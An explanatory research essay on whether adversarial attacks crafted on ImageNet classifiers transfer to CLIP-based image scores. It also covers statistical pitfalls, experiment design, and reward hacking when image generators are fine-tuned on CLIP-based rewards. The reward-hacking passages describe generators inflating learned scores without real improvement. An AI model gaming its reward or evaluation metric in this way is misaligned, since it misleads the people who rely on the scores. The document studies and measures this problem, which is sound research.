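Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in 2006 in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In the abstract, quoted in *The significance of significance testing* (2012), they point out that large changes in significance can come from differences that could easily be due to chance, which is a separate problem from the familiar one that any threshold is arbitrary.

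*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two p-values, 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would take the first as no evidence of an effect and the second as strong evidence. The corresponding estimates lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they differ by only 1.53 standard errors. If they come from two identical, independent experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either estimate. The difference is therefore only about 1.08 of its own standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

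The error is common. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* finds it in a large share of neuroscience papers and in a well-known study of sexual orientation. That study found a significant effect for a man's number of older brothers and no significant effect for older sisters, which doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

The same calculation can roughly estimate how strong the contrast is between CLIPScore and LPIPS. Suppose each score in the regressions is the average of one round and the p-value for CLIPScore is exactly 0.02. The CLIPScore difference is then 2.62 standard errors from zero, and the LPIPS difference is 0.03 standard errors from zero. If the errors in the two metrics are independent, the gap between these effects is about 1.8 of its own standard errors (p ≈ 0.07). The contrast would be much clearer if the p-value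 for CLIPScore were far below 0.02.

The errors may not be independent, because both metrics score the same images. A direct test would use this pairing by putting the metrics on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation, and computing the difference between them for every image. Regressing this difference on the type of surrogate would then test whether surrogate type affects the two metrics differently. The analyst would still have to decide whether to reverse the sign of one metric, since a worse image has a lower CLIPScore but a higher LPIPS distance.

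### CLIP-IQA as a counter-check

If attacks on transformers generally distort CLIP's outputs, we might expect CLIP-IQA scores to fall when the surrogate is ViT-B/16, because CLIP-IQA also uses a CLIP vision transformer.

This didn't happen on the abstracted labels. The four ViT-B/16 values average 0.8115 and the other twelve average 0.8083. The estimate of $b$ is +0.0032, with a standard error of 0.0022 and a p-value of about 0.18. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.0016 to +0.0080, so if the regression's assumptions hold, any fall is likely to be very small.

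The averages for the separate surrogates are 0.8115 for ViT-B/16, 0.8105 for ConvNeXt-T, 0.8080 for ResNet50 with DeCoWA and 0.8065 for plain ResNet50. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was about 0.01. On the ImageNet labels, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T swapped order, with the ViT-B/16 images scoring 0.002 lower at every budget. Neither this difference nor the order of the averages is strong enough to interpret.

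Hu and colleagues also tested four rival attacks with each of the four surrogate settings, and ViT-B/16 did not produce the lowest average CLIP-IQA score on the abstracted labels with any of them either. One of these attacks, MI-FGSM, adds visible noise to the image. Its scores ranged from 0.474 to 0.551, far below the average of about 0.81 for Hu and colleagues' own method. CLIP-IQA can thus detect a large change in an image, but MI-FGSM's scores fell no further with a transformer surrogate than with the others. They averaged 0.521 with ViT-B/16 and 0.519 across the other three settings.

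This is still only weak evidence against transfer to CLIPScore, because CLIP-IQA measures quality, not content. In an invented example, an attack lowers an image's cosine with "canoe" from 0.30 to 0.27, its cosine with "good photo" from 0.25 to 0.22 and its cosine with "bad photo" from 0.20 to 0.17. The CLIPScore drops by 0.075, but the gap between the two quality prompts stays at 0.05, so the CLIP-IQA score doesn't change.

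CLIP-IQA did not fall, which leaves open whether the attack affects content scores. A fall would have suggested that the attack had transferred, or shown that the picture had become worse.

### One transformer at four budgets

The regressions on LPIPS and CLIP-IQA treat the 16 values as independent, as would a regression on 16 average CLIPScores. The values are not independent, because the four for ViT-B/16 all come from attacks on one network. Any peculiarity of that network affects all four, and adding more budgets doesn't average it out. Statisticians call such groups of related observations *clusters*.

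A simple remedy is to average over the budgets first, leaving one value for each surrogate setting. For LPIPS, these are 0.0473, 0.0400, 0.0435 and 0.0573. The standard error of $b$ barely changes, at 0.0105, but its estimate now has two degrees of freedom instead of 14. The 95 percent interval therefore extends about 0.045 in each direction, which is nearly as large as the average LPIPS distance. With four average CLIPScores, a p-value below 0.02 would require a *t* of about 7, compared with 2.62 for 16 independent values.

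Clustering matters even more if the data points are images. All 6,000 images in a round share a surrogate and a budget, so their scores may be slightly correlated. With $m$ images per cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between images in the same cluster, the variance of a cluster's average is larger than it would be for independent images by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is only 0.001 (also an invented figure), the factor is about 7 and the true standard error is about 2.6 times the reported one. A difference that seemed to be 2.6 standard errors from zero would actually be about one standard error from zero.

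A *permutation test* shows the limits of the design without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. If the type of surrogate makes no difference, the label "transformer" could just as well belong to any of the four settings. The test gives the label to each setting in turn, recalculates the difference and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Because there are only four ways to assign the label, the p-value can't be less than 1/4, even if the ViT-B/16 images have the lowest CLIPScores.

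Counting both tasks doesn't lower the minimum p-value of 1/4, since the same four settings appear in each. The minimum is arguably 1/3, because ResNet50 with DeCoWA uses the same network as plain ResNet50, leaving only three distinct networks. Shuffling the 16 runs separately would give 1,820 ways to choose four as the transformer runs and could produce a p-value of about 0.0005. But that would test only whether these particular runs differ, not whether transformers in general differ from convolutional networks.

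Hu and colleagues reject the hypothesis that CLIPScore is independent of the choice of surrogate. A large, consistent gap between ViT-B/16 and the other settings would be a fair reason to reject it. But they go further and attribute the gap to the architecture that ViT-B/16 shares with CLIPScore's network, which is harder to justify.

ViT-B/16 differs from the other surrogates in more than its architecture. The "B" stands for "base", a mid-sized model, whereas ConvNeXt-T is the "tiny" version of its family. The networks may also differ in accuracy, training, and how confidently they classify generated pictures. The attack usually stops once the surrogate's confidence in the correct labels is low, so any of these differences could affect where and how much it changes an image. Because the study includes only one transformer, these properties are perfectly *confounded* with architecture, so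 the data can't separate their effects.

A gap in CLIPScore could also come from a real change in the images' content. More images would make the gap easier to detect but would not show whether it came from the images or from CLIP.

### A test with several surrogates and several scorers

To separate these explanations, a study would need to use several surrogates of each type and score every image with several networks. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*, because every surrogate is paired with every scoring network. If the attack damaged the picture itself, all the scoring networks should give it a lower score. If the attack transfers mainly between related networks, each network's score should fall further when the surrogate is related to it.

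OpenAI's CLIP models would suit this purpose because they include both transformers and convolutional networks trained on the same captions. Hu and colleagues used six of them as targets in their experiment with four vehicles. The surrogates could be eight ImageNet classifiers, four transformers and four convolutional networks, matched as closely as possible for size and accuracy. DeCoWA would have to be used with all eight surrogates or none.

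The outcome should be the attacked image's score minus its exemplar's:

$$d = s(x_{\text{adv}}) - s(x_{\text{exemplar}})$$

Taking the difference $d$ between the paired scores removes much of the variation unrelated to the attack. Some labels get low CLIPScores because CLIP handles the word badly or the generator draws the object poorly, and both problems affect both images in a pair. For example, with an invented standard deviation of 0.08 for the scores and an invented correlation of 0.9 between the two images' scores, the standard deviation of $d$ is 0.036. This is less than half the standard deviation of the scores.

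Hu and colleagues' images already come with exemplars, but their method blends part of the attacked image's border into each one. For this test, researchers should save each exemplar before it is blended. They should also steer some images in random directions under the same budget, to measure how much the scores fall when the change isn't aimed at any classifier.

Scores from different CLIP models aren't directly comparable, so each scorer's $d$ should be divided by the standard deviation of its scores for the exemplars. The model is then

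$$d_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma R_{ij} + \pi_k + e_{ijk}$$

for surrogate $i$, scorer $j$ and text $k$. The overall average change is $\mu$. The term $\alpha_i$ allows some surrogates to lower all scores more than others, as they would if they did more damage to the pictures. The term $\beta_j$ allows some scorers to react more strongly, and $\pi_k$ does the same for the texts. $R_{ij}$ is 1 if the surrogate and the scorer have the same type of architecture and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra change for related pairs. This is an *interaction*, an effect that depends on the combination of surrogate and scorer. Transfer between related networks predicts a negative $\gamma$.

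With the results averaged within each type, the estimate needs only four numbers:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(d_{CC} + d_{VV}) - (d_{CV} + d_{VC})\right]$$

The first letter gives the surrogate's type and the second gives the scorer's, with C for convolutional and V for vision transformer. The numbers in the next table are all invented and show average changes in score, in standard deviations.

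| Invented result | C surrogate, C scorer | C surrogate, V scorer | V surrogate, C scorer | V surrogate, V scorer | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fall for related pairs | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| No extra fall | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |
| No extra fall, intact images only | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

In each of the top two rows, the transformer scorer's score falls by 0.30 with a convolutional surrogate and by 0.40 with a transformer surrogate. A regression like the one Hu and colleagues ran, with a single transformer as the scorer, would estimate a difference of −0.10 in both rows. Only the convolutional scorer's results differ between the rows. In the first, its score falls less with a transformer surrogate than with a convolutional one, so the attack on the transformer can't simply have damaged the pictures more. In the second, both scorers'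 scores fall by an extra 0.10 with a transformer surrogate, as they would if that attack had damaged the pictures more.

A zero interaction doesn't rule out all transfer. An attack could distort every scorer equally, perhaps because they all rely on the same faint textures, and in the regression this would look the same as damage to the picture. Human labels can distinguish the two. People would see each attacked image beside its exemplar, in random order and without knowing which was which, and choose the better match for the text. Asking only whether both pictures show a canoe would be too coarse, because CLIPScore can respond to fog or a blurred mast even when the object is the same.

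The bottom row of the table shows a result that would refute transfer. It includes only images that people judged to fit the text as well as their exemplars, and their scores hardly fall for any combination of surrogate and scorer. The larger falls among all images must then have come from images that had actually become worse. If the scores of intact images instead fell by 0.20 or more with every scorer, the attack would have transferred broadly, and the surrogate's architecture would matter little.

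The interaction can be misleading if some scorers are more sensitive than others. Suppose attacks on transformers do twice as much real damage as attacks on convolutional networks, and transformer scorers fall 1.5 times as far as convolutional ones for the same damage. The four changes might then be −0.20, −0.30, −0.40 and −0.60, in the table's order. The formula gives $\hat{\gamma} = -0.05$ even though nothing has transferred. You can see the mistake by comparing ratios, because the transformer scorer falls 1.5 times as far as the convolutional one with either surrogate. The top row of the table is more convincing because each scorer falls furthest with its own type of surrogate, which differences in sensitivity alone can't produce.

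Varying the text would add another check. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* considers longer descriptions and a score that compares separate regions of an image with detailed descriptions of the object. If a picture no longer shows a canoe, its scores should fall for "canoe", for a description of a narrow open boat and for the region that contains the hull. If only the score for "canoe" falls, the attack probably affected one narrow aspect of CLIP's response.

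The analysis should again treat each surrogate as one observation, however many images it produced. Each surrogate's value is the average change on the transformer scorers minus the average change on the convolutional scorers. Suppose these values are −0.15, −0.12, −0.09 and −0.07 for the four transformer surrogates and −0.05, −0.03, +0.01 and +0.02 for the four convolutional ones (again invented). There are 70 ways to choose four surrogates out of eight, and the transformer surrogates have the lowest total of any choice, so the permutation test's one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If the convolutional surrogate at −0.05 had been at −0.08 instead, one other choice would have a lower total, and the p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029.

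With three surrogates of each type, the p-value could be no lower than 1/20, and a single exception to the pattern would raise it. More images per surrogate would make each of the eight numbers more precise, but testing whether the pattern holds for transformers in general would require more surrogates.

Even then, a shared architecture might not matter most. The surrogates could also include convolutional and transformer CLIP models, attacked in the same way as the classifiers. The regression would then have one interaction term for shared architecture and another for shared training on captions. If attacks crafted on a convolutional CLIP model lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's scores for intact images more than attacks crafted on a ViT classifier did, training would matter more than architecture. Hu and colleagues would still be right that the attack had transferred, but their explanation would need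 to change.

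## Image generators steered by relatives of the scoring model

The attack on the canoe picture steers a generator away from the right label. Developers usually steer generators toward the right label or text, using one network as the guide, and then often measure the improvement with a related network. Though not intended as an attack, this steering may follow the same kind of gradient, so it can raise the score without improving the picture. Researchers suspected this problem years before Hu and colleagues' test, first in metrics that use an ImageNet classifier and then in CLIP scores.

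### Classifier guidance

Hu and colleagues avoided the Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which both use Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. The Inception Score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many different labels. FID measures how much the averages and correlations of the classifier's features differ between generated and real images, so lower is better.

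*Classifier guidance*, a 2021 technique, uses the gradient of a separate classifier to push each denoising step towards the wanted label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the resulting distribution of images $x$ for a label $c$ as

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\; p(c \mid x)^{w}$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the generator's own distribution, $p(c \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the label and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the generator is equally likely to produce two canoe pictures, and the classifier's confidence in "canoe" is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. With $w = 1$ the first becomes 1.5 times as likely as the second, and with $w = 4$ about 5 times.

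Ho and Salimans pointed out that this procedure resembles a gradient-based attack on a classifier. Guidance might therefore improve FID and the Inception Score only because it is adversarial to networks of that kind. They tested this by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to denoise images both with and without the label, and guided it with the difference between its two noise estimates:

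$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x, c) - w\,\epsilon(x)$$

On ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.3 reduced FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised the Inception Score from 82 to 158. The best FID the paper lists for a classifier-guided model is 2.97, but this comparison slightly favours the new method because it runs the generator twice per step. With half as many steps, which the paper describes as the fair comparison, the new method's FID was 3.04.

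Large gains on these metrics therefore don't require classifier gradients. Some of the earlier gains from classifier guidance may still not have been genuine, because a good score from a second method is weak evidence about the first. The Inception Score also kept rising long after FID had begun to worsen. At $w = 4$, the Inception Score reached 421, while FID was 21.5, about three times its value without guidance.

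*NatADiff* (2025) later used the same technique for deliberate attacks, guiding a diffusion model towards images that a classifier would mislabel. It found that stronger guidance produced more successful attacks, and concluded that adversarial guidance works by the same mechanisms as ordinary guidance.

### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, found what looked like the same problem in CLIP scores. GLIDE is a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. They compared classifier-free guidance with *CLIP guidance*, which shifts the average $\mu$ of each denoising step by

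$$s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t) \cdot g(c)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text networks, $s$ is the strength of the guidance and Σ is the variance of the step. Apart from the scaling of the embeddings, this is the gradient that an attacker would use to inflate a CLIPScore.

When Nichol and colleagues increased the guidance strength, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance did as well or better on the other automatic comparisons, such as FID against Inception Score. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score, so they asked people to compare the images. They used the best strength for each method, collected 1,000 paired comparisons for realism and 1,000 for fit to the caption, and converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also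 used in chess.

| Guidance | Realism | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

A rating difference of $D$ corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$. Classifier-free images should therefore beat CLIP-guided ones about 62 percent of the time on fit to the caption and 71 percent on realism. But CLIP-guided images should beat unguided ones about 69 percent of the time on fit to the caption, so some of the rise in CLIP score reflected a real improvement in fit.

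The guiding and scoring models were related but separate networks. Nichol and colleagues trained the guiding model themselves, a large vision transformer for noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. Half of its training data came from the dataset used for CLIP. The scoring model was the public CLIP ViT-B/16. If the explanation is right, guidance from one CLIP model inflated the scores given by another that differed in size, patch size and some of its training data.

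The human ratings show that the two methods' CLIP scores were misleading, but they don't show why. People may have rated CLIP-guided images as worse matches for their captions because the images looked less realistic, or CLIP may give high scores to some visible feature that people don't associate with the caption. Either could happen without an adversarial pattern in the pixels.

CLIP did better at selecting finished images. In 83 percent of comparisons, people judged that GLIDE's images fit the caption better than those of DALL-E, an earlier generator. This fell to 71 percent when CLIP first picked the best of DALL-E's images. Selection is limited to images the generator already makes, so it leaves less room for unusual pixel patterns than following CLIP's gradient does.

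### FID and shared ImageNet features

Selection can still distort a score considerably. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2. They gave each portrait a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and sampled 50,000 portraits in proportion to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 without any change to the pixels. Visible flaws were about as common in the portraits with the highest weights as in those with the lowest.

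ImageNet has no label for a face, so Inception-V3 represents portraits partly through features for incidental things such as seat belts and bow ties. FID improves if these features appear as often in the generated set as in the real one, even if the faces look no better.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recomputed the distance for the same portraits with features from other networks. It fell by 37 percent with ResNet-50, another classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and by 12.7 percent with SwAV, which was trained without labels. It fell by only 4.3 percent with CLIP ViT-B/32, CLIPScore's default network. The CLIP distance does respond to visible improvement, since it fell by about 40 percent in another comparison where the pictures looked better. More than half of the false gain therefore carried over to the other ImageNet classifier, but very little carried over to CLIP.

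The effect on CLIP was smaller than that of the patterns from ImageNet classifiers in Huang and colleagues' tests. The method may explain the difference, because choosing among ordinary generated portraits can't produce the pixel patterns that an attack adds.

The same distortion can arise by accident. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. In Projected FastGAN, the discriminator uses features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found many more distorted faces in Projected FastGAN's portraits than in StyleGAN2's, although the two models had similar FID. The distance based on CLIP features correctly favoured StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think information about ImageNet classes leaked into the generator through the discriminator. EfficientNet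 and Inception-V3, the network FID uses, have different architectures, so their shared training on ImageNet would be the link, though the two generators also differ in design.

### Training generators on CLIP-based rewards

CLIP could serve as a check on FID because no one had used it to train those generators. Many developers now fine-tune generators to maximise a *reward*, an automatic score for each image, and many rewards are closely related to CLIPScore. HPSv2 and PickScore are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between images. A common aesthetic score adds a small predictor to CLIP's image features and ignores the text. ImageReward uses BLIP, a different image-and-text model. *ReCAST* (2026) computes both CLIPScore and HPSv2 as the cosine between image and text embeddings, using CLIP ViT-L/14 for CLIPScore and a fine-tuned ViT-H/14 for HPSv2. Its CLIPScore therefore omits the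 factor of 2.5 and doesn't use the default network.

*Reward hacking* means that the reward rises without a matching improvement in the images. Some training methods follow the reward model's gradient, as a white-box attack does. Others, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), use only the scores. GRPO generates a group of images for each text and converts each image's reward $R_i$ into an advantage

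$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

which determines how strongly training favours that image. Suppose four images have rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as they would be if the rewards were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) blames this magnification of tiny gaps for reward hacking. When it trained a generator on HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated.

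Access to gradients also affects whether CLIPScore rises. *FewStepRL* (2026) trained generators on the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. CLIPScore ended lower than it began in all five standard runs that used only group advantages. PickScore varied most between images and so dominated the sum. All three scores rose in the two runs that used the full gradient, with CLIPScore going from about 0.289 to 0.322 in one and 0.317 in the other.

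### Whether one CLIP-based score raises another

*FewStepRL* also trained on single rewards and found little sign that training on one CLIP-based score inflates the others. Such inflation would be expected if the scores shared most of their weaknesses. Training on HPSv2 alone raised HPSv2 to 0.395, the highest value of any variant, but left CLIPScore between 0.284 and 0.288, slightly below its starting value. Training on CLIPScore alone left HPSv2 and PickScore within their starting ranges. It also reduced the aesthetic score by 0.64 to 0.98 and the accuracy of written words in the images by 0.18 to 0.19.

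*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, with HPS as the reward. The aesthetic score rose with the reward, but PickScore did not rise consistently, although it, like HPS, is a fine-tuned CLIP model. Neither did VQAScore or UnifiedReward, which use other kinds of model. The trained model also became worse at placing the right objects in the picture.

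Two scores don't always rise and fall together, even when they use the same image network. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) selected generated images by various scores, including a CLIPScore and an aesthetic score that used the same large CLIP model. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) notes that selecting by either of these two could make the other worse. Like CLIPScore and CLIP-IQA, they depend on different directions in the embedding.

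In other experiments, optimising one score did raise others. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimised PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3 and found that HPSv2, CLIPScore and VQAScore also rose. When it optimised CLIPScore on three generators, its method also had the highest VQAScore on each. VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about images to judge whether the picture shows what the text describes, so it is a more independent check than another CLIP model would be. These gains probably come at least partly from images that match the text better.

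*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) chose the generator's starting noise to improve one preference score at a time. Gains on HPSv2 and PickScore carried over to other preference scores more often than gains on ImageReward did. A shared CLIP origin could explain this, but HPSv2 and PickScore may also be better measures of what people like.

### When people and unrelated scorers disagree

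*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares human ratings of images from Stable Diffusion 3 and from a version trained on PickScore, a CLIP-based reward. The training used Flow-GRPO, a form of GRPO for this type of generator. Raters found the trained version's images more attractive but lower in quality. Mao and colleagues also noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality reference images. Freiberger and colleagues' attack images had similarly outscored real photographs, but here the high scores came from ordinary training.

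Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a large multimodal model, as the judge. The table shows its average ratings for two sizes of Janus-Pro before and after training on HPS.

| Model | Fit to text | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| 1B, after | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| 7B, before | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| 7B, after | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |

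Training improved the smaller model on all three measures. The larger model's images became more attractive but less realistic, and they matched the text slightly less well. Weak generators may have more room for real improvement, which would make a rising reward more misleading for strong ones, but a comparison of two sizes of one model isn't enough to establish that.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes reward hacking with PickScore as relatively minor. After 1,020 steps of Flow-GRPO on PickScore, scores on HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward were on average 16 percent higher than the untrained generator's. After training on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear, they were on average 16 percent lower. *GARDO* (2025) found that training on HPSv2 added unnecessary detail to pictures but improved their overall quality. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained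 Human Preference* (2025), which uses a method designed to avoid reward hacking, reports that training on three CLIP-based rewards made images more realistic without hacking, though plain CLIP helped least.

Rewards that don't use CLIP can cause the same problem. *GDRO* (2026) examined versions of FLUX.1 trained with Flow-GRPO on how accurately they rendered text and on GenEval. A user study found that image quality had dropped, and UnifiedReward ratings were generally worst where the training reward was highest. So a gap between a rising reward and other judgments is not, by itself, evidence of a shared network.

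### Adversarial patterns, missed flaws and style

The most direct evidence for an adversarial explanation comes from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 using its gradient, and measured how far a small, worst-case change to an image could lower the reward $r$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta)\Big]$$

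High *sharpness* means that the reward depends on fine details that a slight change can destroy. Across training, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, both of which Kim and Sim used as substitutes for human preference. Anything that changes steadily during training could show such correlations, so their intervention is more informative. They trained on the lowest reward near each image instead of the image's own reward, and report less reward hacking. This fits the adversarial explanation, although the change might also help by making training more conservative in general.

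Hong and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the reward models miss visible flaws. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same text, with artefacts such as duplicated limbs in only one image. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in only 42 percent of pairs, and ImageReward's score was higher in 68 percent. A generator trained on HPS can therefore produce distorted objects and lose little reward, even if it exploits no hidden pattern.

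Some of the gap also comes from visible changes in the pictures, such as their style, rather than from transfer to the metric. Mao and colleagues find that CLIP-based rewards favour oversaturated colours, which many people may like at first glance but not find realistic. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator trained on a reward other than PickScore improved its PickScore at first, but the score stalled or fell as training continued. The generator drifted towards an anime style and sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt.

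All of these experiments compare different pictures, whereas Ganz and Elad kept the content nearly fixed with changes of two brightness levels. Many also report the same reward they trained on, so the surrogate and the scorer are the same model. GLIDE's comparison is closer to a transfer test because it used two different CLIP models, but both were trained to match images with captions. None of these cases isolates the effect of an ImageNet classifier on CLIPScore.

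They do show that ordinary development can produce misleading scores, usually in the generator's favour. A developer who used a CLIP model to make the canoe more recognisable could get a high score for a picture that people don't find any better.

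## Evaluating generated images when the scorer may be affected

If an attack may have distorted CLIPScore, an evaluator can compare the attacked image with its unattacked exemplar instead of its text, as Hu and colleagues do with the canoe picture. Other researchers have trained scorers to resist attacks, cleaned images before scoring them, or used a different kind of scorer. Any of these methods can fail on images like the canoe picture, so a careful evaluation needs more than one of them and some human ratings.

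### Comparing an attacked image with its exemplar

The exemplar is useful only if it shows a canoe. Hu and colleagues take a classifier's correct label as evidence that it does, then use LPIPS or MS-SSIM to measure how much the attacked image differs from the exemplar.

The success rates that Hu and colleagues report are *relative*, counting only images with a correctly classified exemplar:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\#\{i : \text{attack } i \text{ succeeds and exemplar } i \text{ is correct}\}}{K \cdot \text{Acc}}$$

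$K$ is the number of exemplars and Acc is the classifier's accuracy on them, so the denominator is the number of exemplars it classifies correctly. Suppose someone generates ten canoe exemplars, each with an attacked copy, and the classifier labels eight of the exemplars correctly. It misclassifies the attacked copies of four of those eight, and both images in the other two pairs. The plain success rate is 6/10, or 60 percent, but the relative rate is 4/8, or 50 percent.

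When exemplar accuracy is low, the relative rate describes only a small part of the data. Hu and colleagues also attacked three-dimensional objects and reported a relative rate of 92.2 percent, but this rate covers only the 21.5 percent of objects that the classifier recognised without an attack.

Hu and colleagues use the relative rate to prove a lower bound on an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the surrogate recognises an exemplar with probability at least $p_s$. The attacker generates pairs until the surrogate recognises an exemplar, then uses its attacked copy. If the relative rate is $p$, this succeeds with probability at least $p(1-\eta)$ within $\lceil \ln \eta / \ln(1-p_s) \rceil$ attempts, where $\eta$ is a failure probability the attacker will accept. With $p = 0.55$, $p_s = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.01$, six attempts are enough for a success rate of at least 54 percent.

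The most important of the proof's several assumptions, which Hu and colleagues call *Non-Positive Attack*, is that nothing pushed the exemplar towards the right label. For example, a generator could draw a vague brown shape and add a faint pattern that makes classifiers label it "canoe". If the attacked copy lacks the pattern and is labelled "log", the pair would count as a successful attack with a tiny LPIPS distance, although neither picture shows a canoe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may still be inadequate because it depends on this assumption.

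Their own exemplars come from ordinary denoising, apart from the blended border, so the assumption is reasonable for them. It is riskier for a generator that someone else built to do well on the benchmark. Classifier guidance would violate it even if nobody meant to cheat, because it steers images towards the right label.

LPIPS distances can also be wrong. Kettunen and colleagues produced very different images with small LPIPS distances between them, but they did so by optimising against LPIPS, which Hu and colleagues' attack doesn't do. Hu and colleagues' attack is more likely to make the distance too large, so the images would seem less faithful than they are. Changing the LPIPS backbone gives limited protection, since Ghildyal and Liu found that attacks on one version transfer to others. MS-SSIM is a useful second measure because it doesn't use a neural network.

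Comparing attacked images with unattacked ones can reveal changes that a reference-free score misses. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and ImageNet labels as the task, the SD-NAE attack had an average CLIP-IQA score of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for Hu and colleagues' method. But its average LPIPS distance from the exemplar was 0.459, compared with 0.038, and its MS-SSIM was 0.441, compared with 0.956. SD-NAE's images may well look good, given their CLIP-IQA score, but they are not close to the unattacked ones.

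The opposite mistake is also possible, because an attacked picture could show a good canoe in a different pose and still have a large LPIPS distance. The exemplar method therefore suits only attacks whose output stays close to the unattacked image. It also requires control of the generator, so it can't be used on a picture found on the web.

### Scorers trained to resist attacks

Another approach is to keep the scorer but retrain its network. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested two ways of doing this for CLIP's image network. One of them, FARE, minimises

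$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \right\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original image network and $\phi$ is the retrained one. Training finds the small change δ that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the network to bring the embedding back to where the original CLIP would have put the unaltered image. It needs no labels or captions. The other method, TeCoA, trains the network to choose the right ImageNet label for attacked images.

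Croce and colleagues used both networks as full-reference metrics, by comparing the embeddings of two images. They tested how often the metrics matched people's judgments about which of two images was closer to a reference, and the table gives the percentage that matched. The NIGHTS dataset contains high-resolution synthetic images, and BAPPS contains the distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues collected for LPIPS. The attack used each metric's own gradients to change the reference by up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. DreamSim and this version of LipSim had been fine-tuned on NIGHTS, and R-LPIPS on BAPPS.

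| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| The same, trained with FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| The same, trained with TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 29.2 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, most robust on NIGHTS | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |

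Adversarial training improved agreement with people here even without an attack, although it usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses faint patterns and leaves features that are more meaningful to people. The protection is far from complete, since the attack still reversed most of the correct judgments of both retrained networks on BAPPS.

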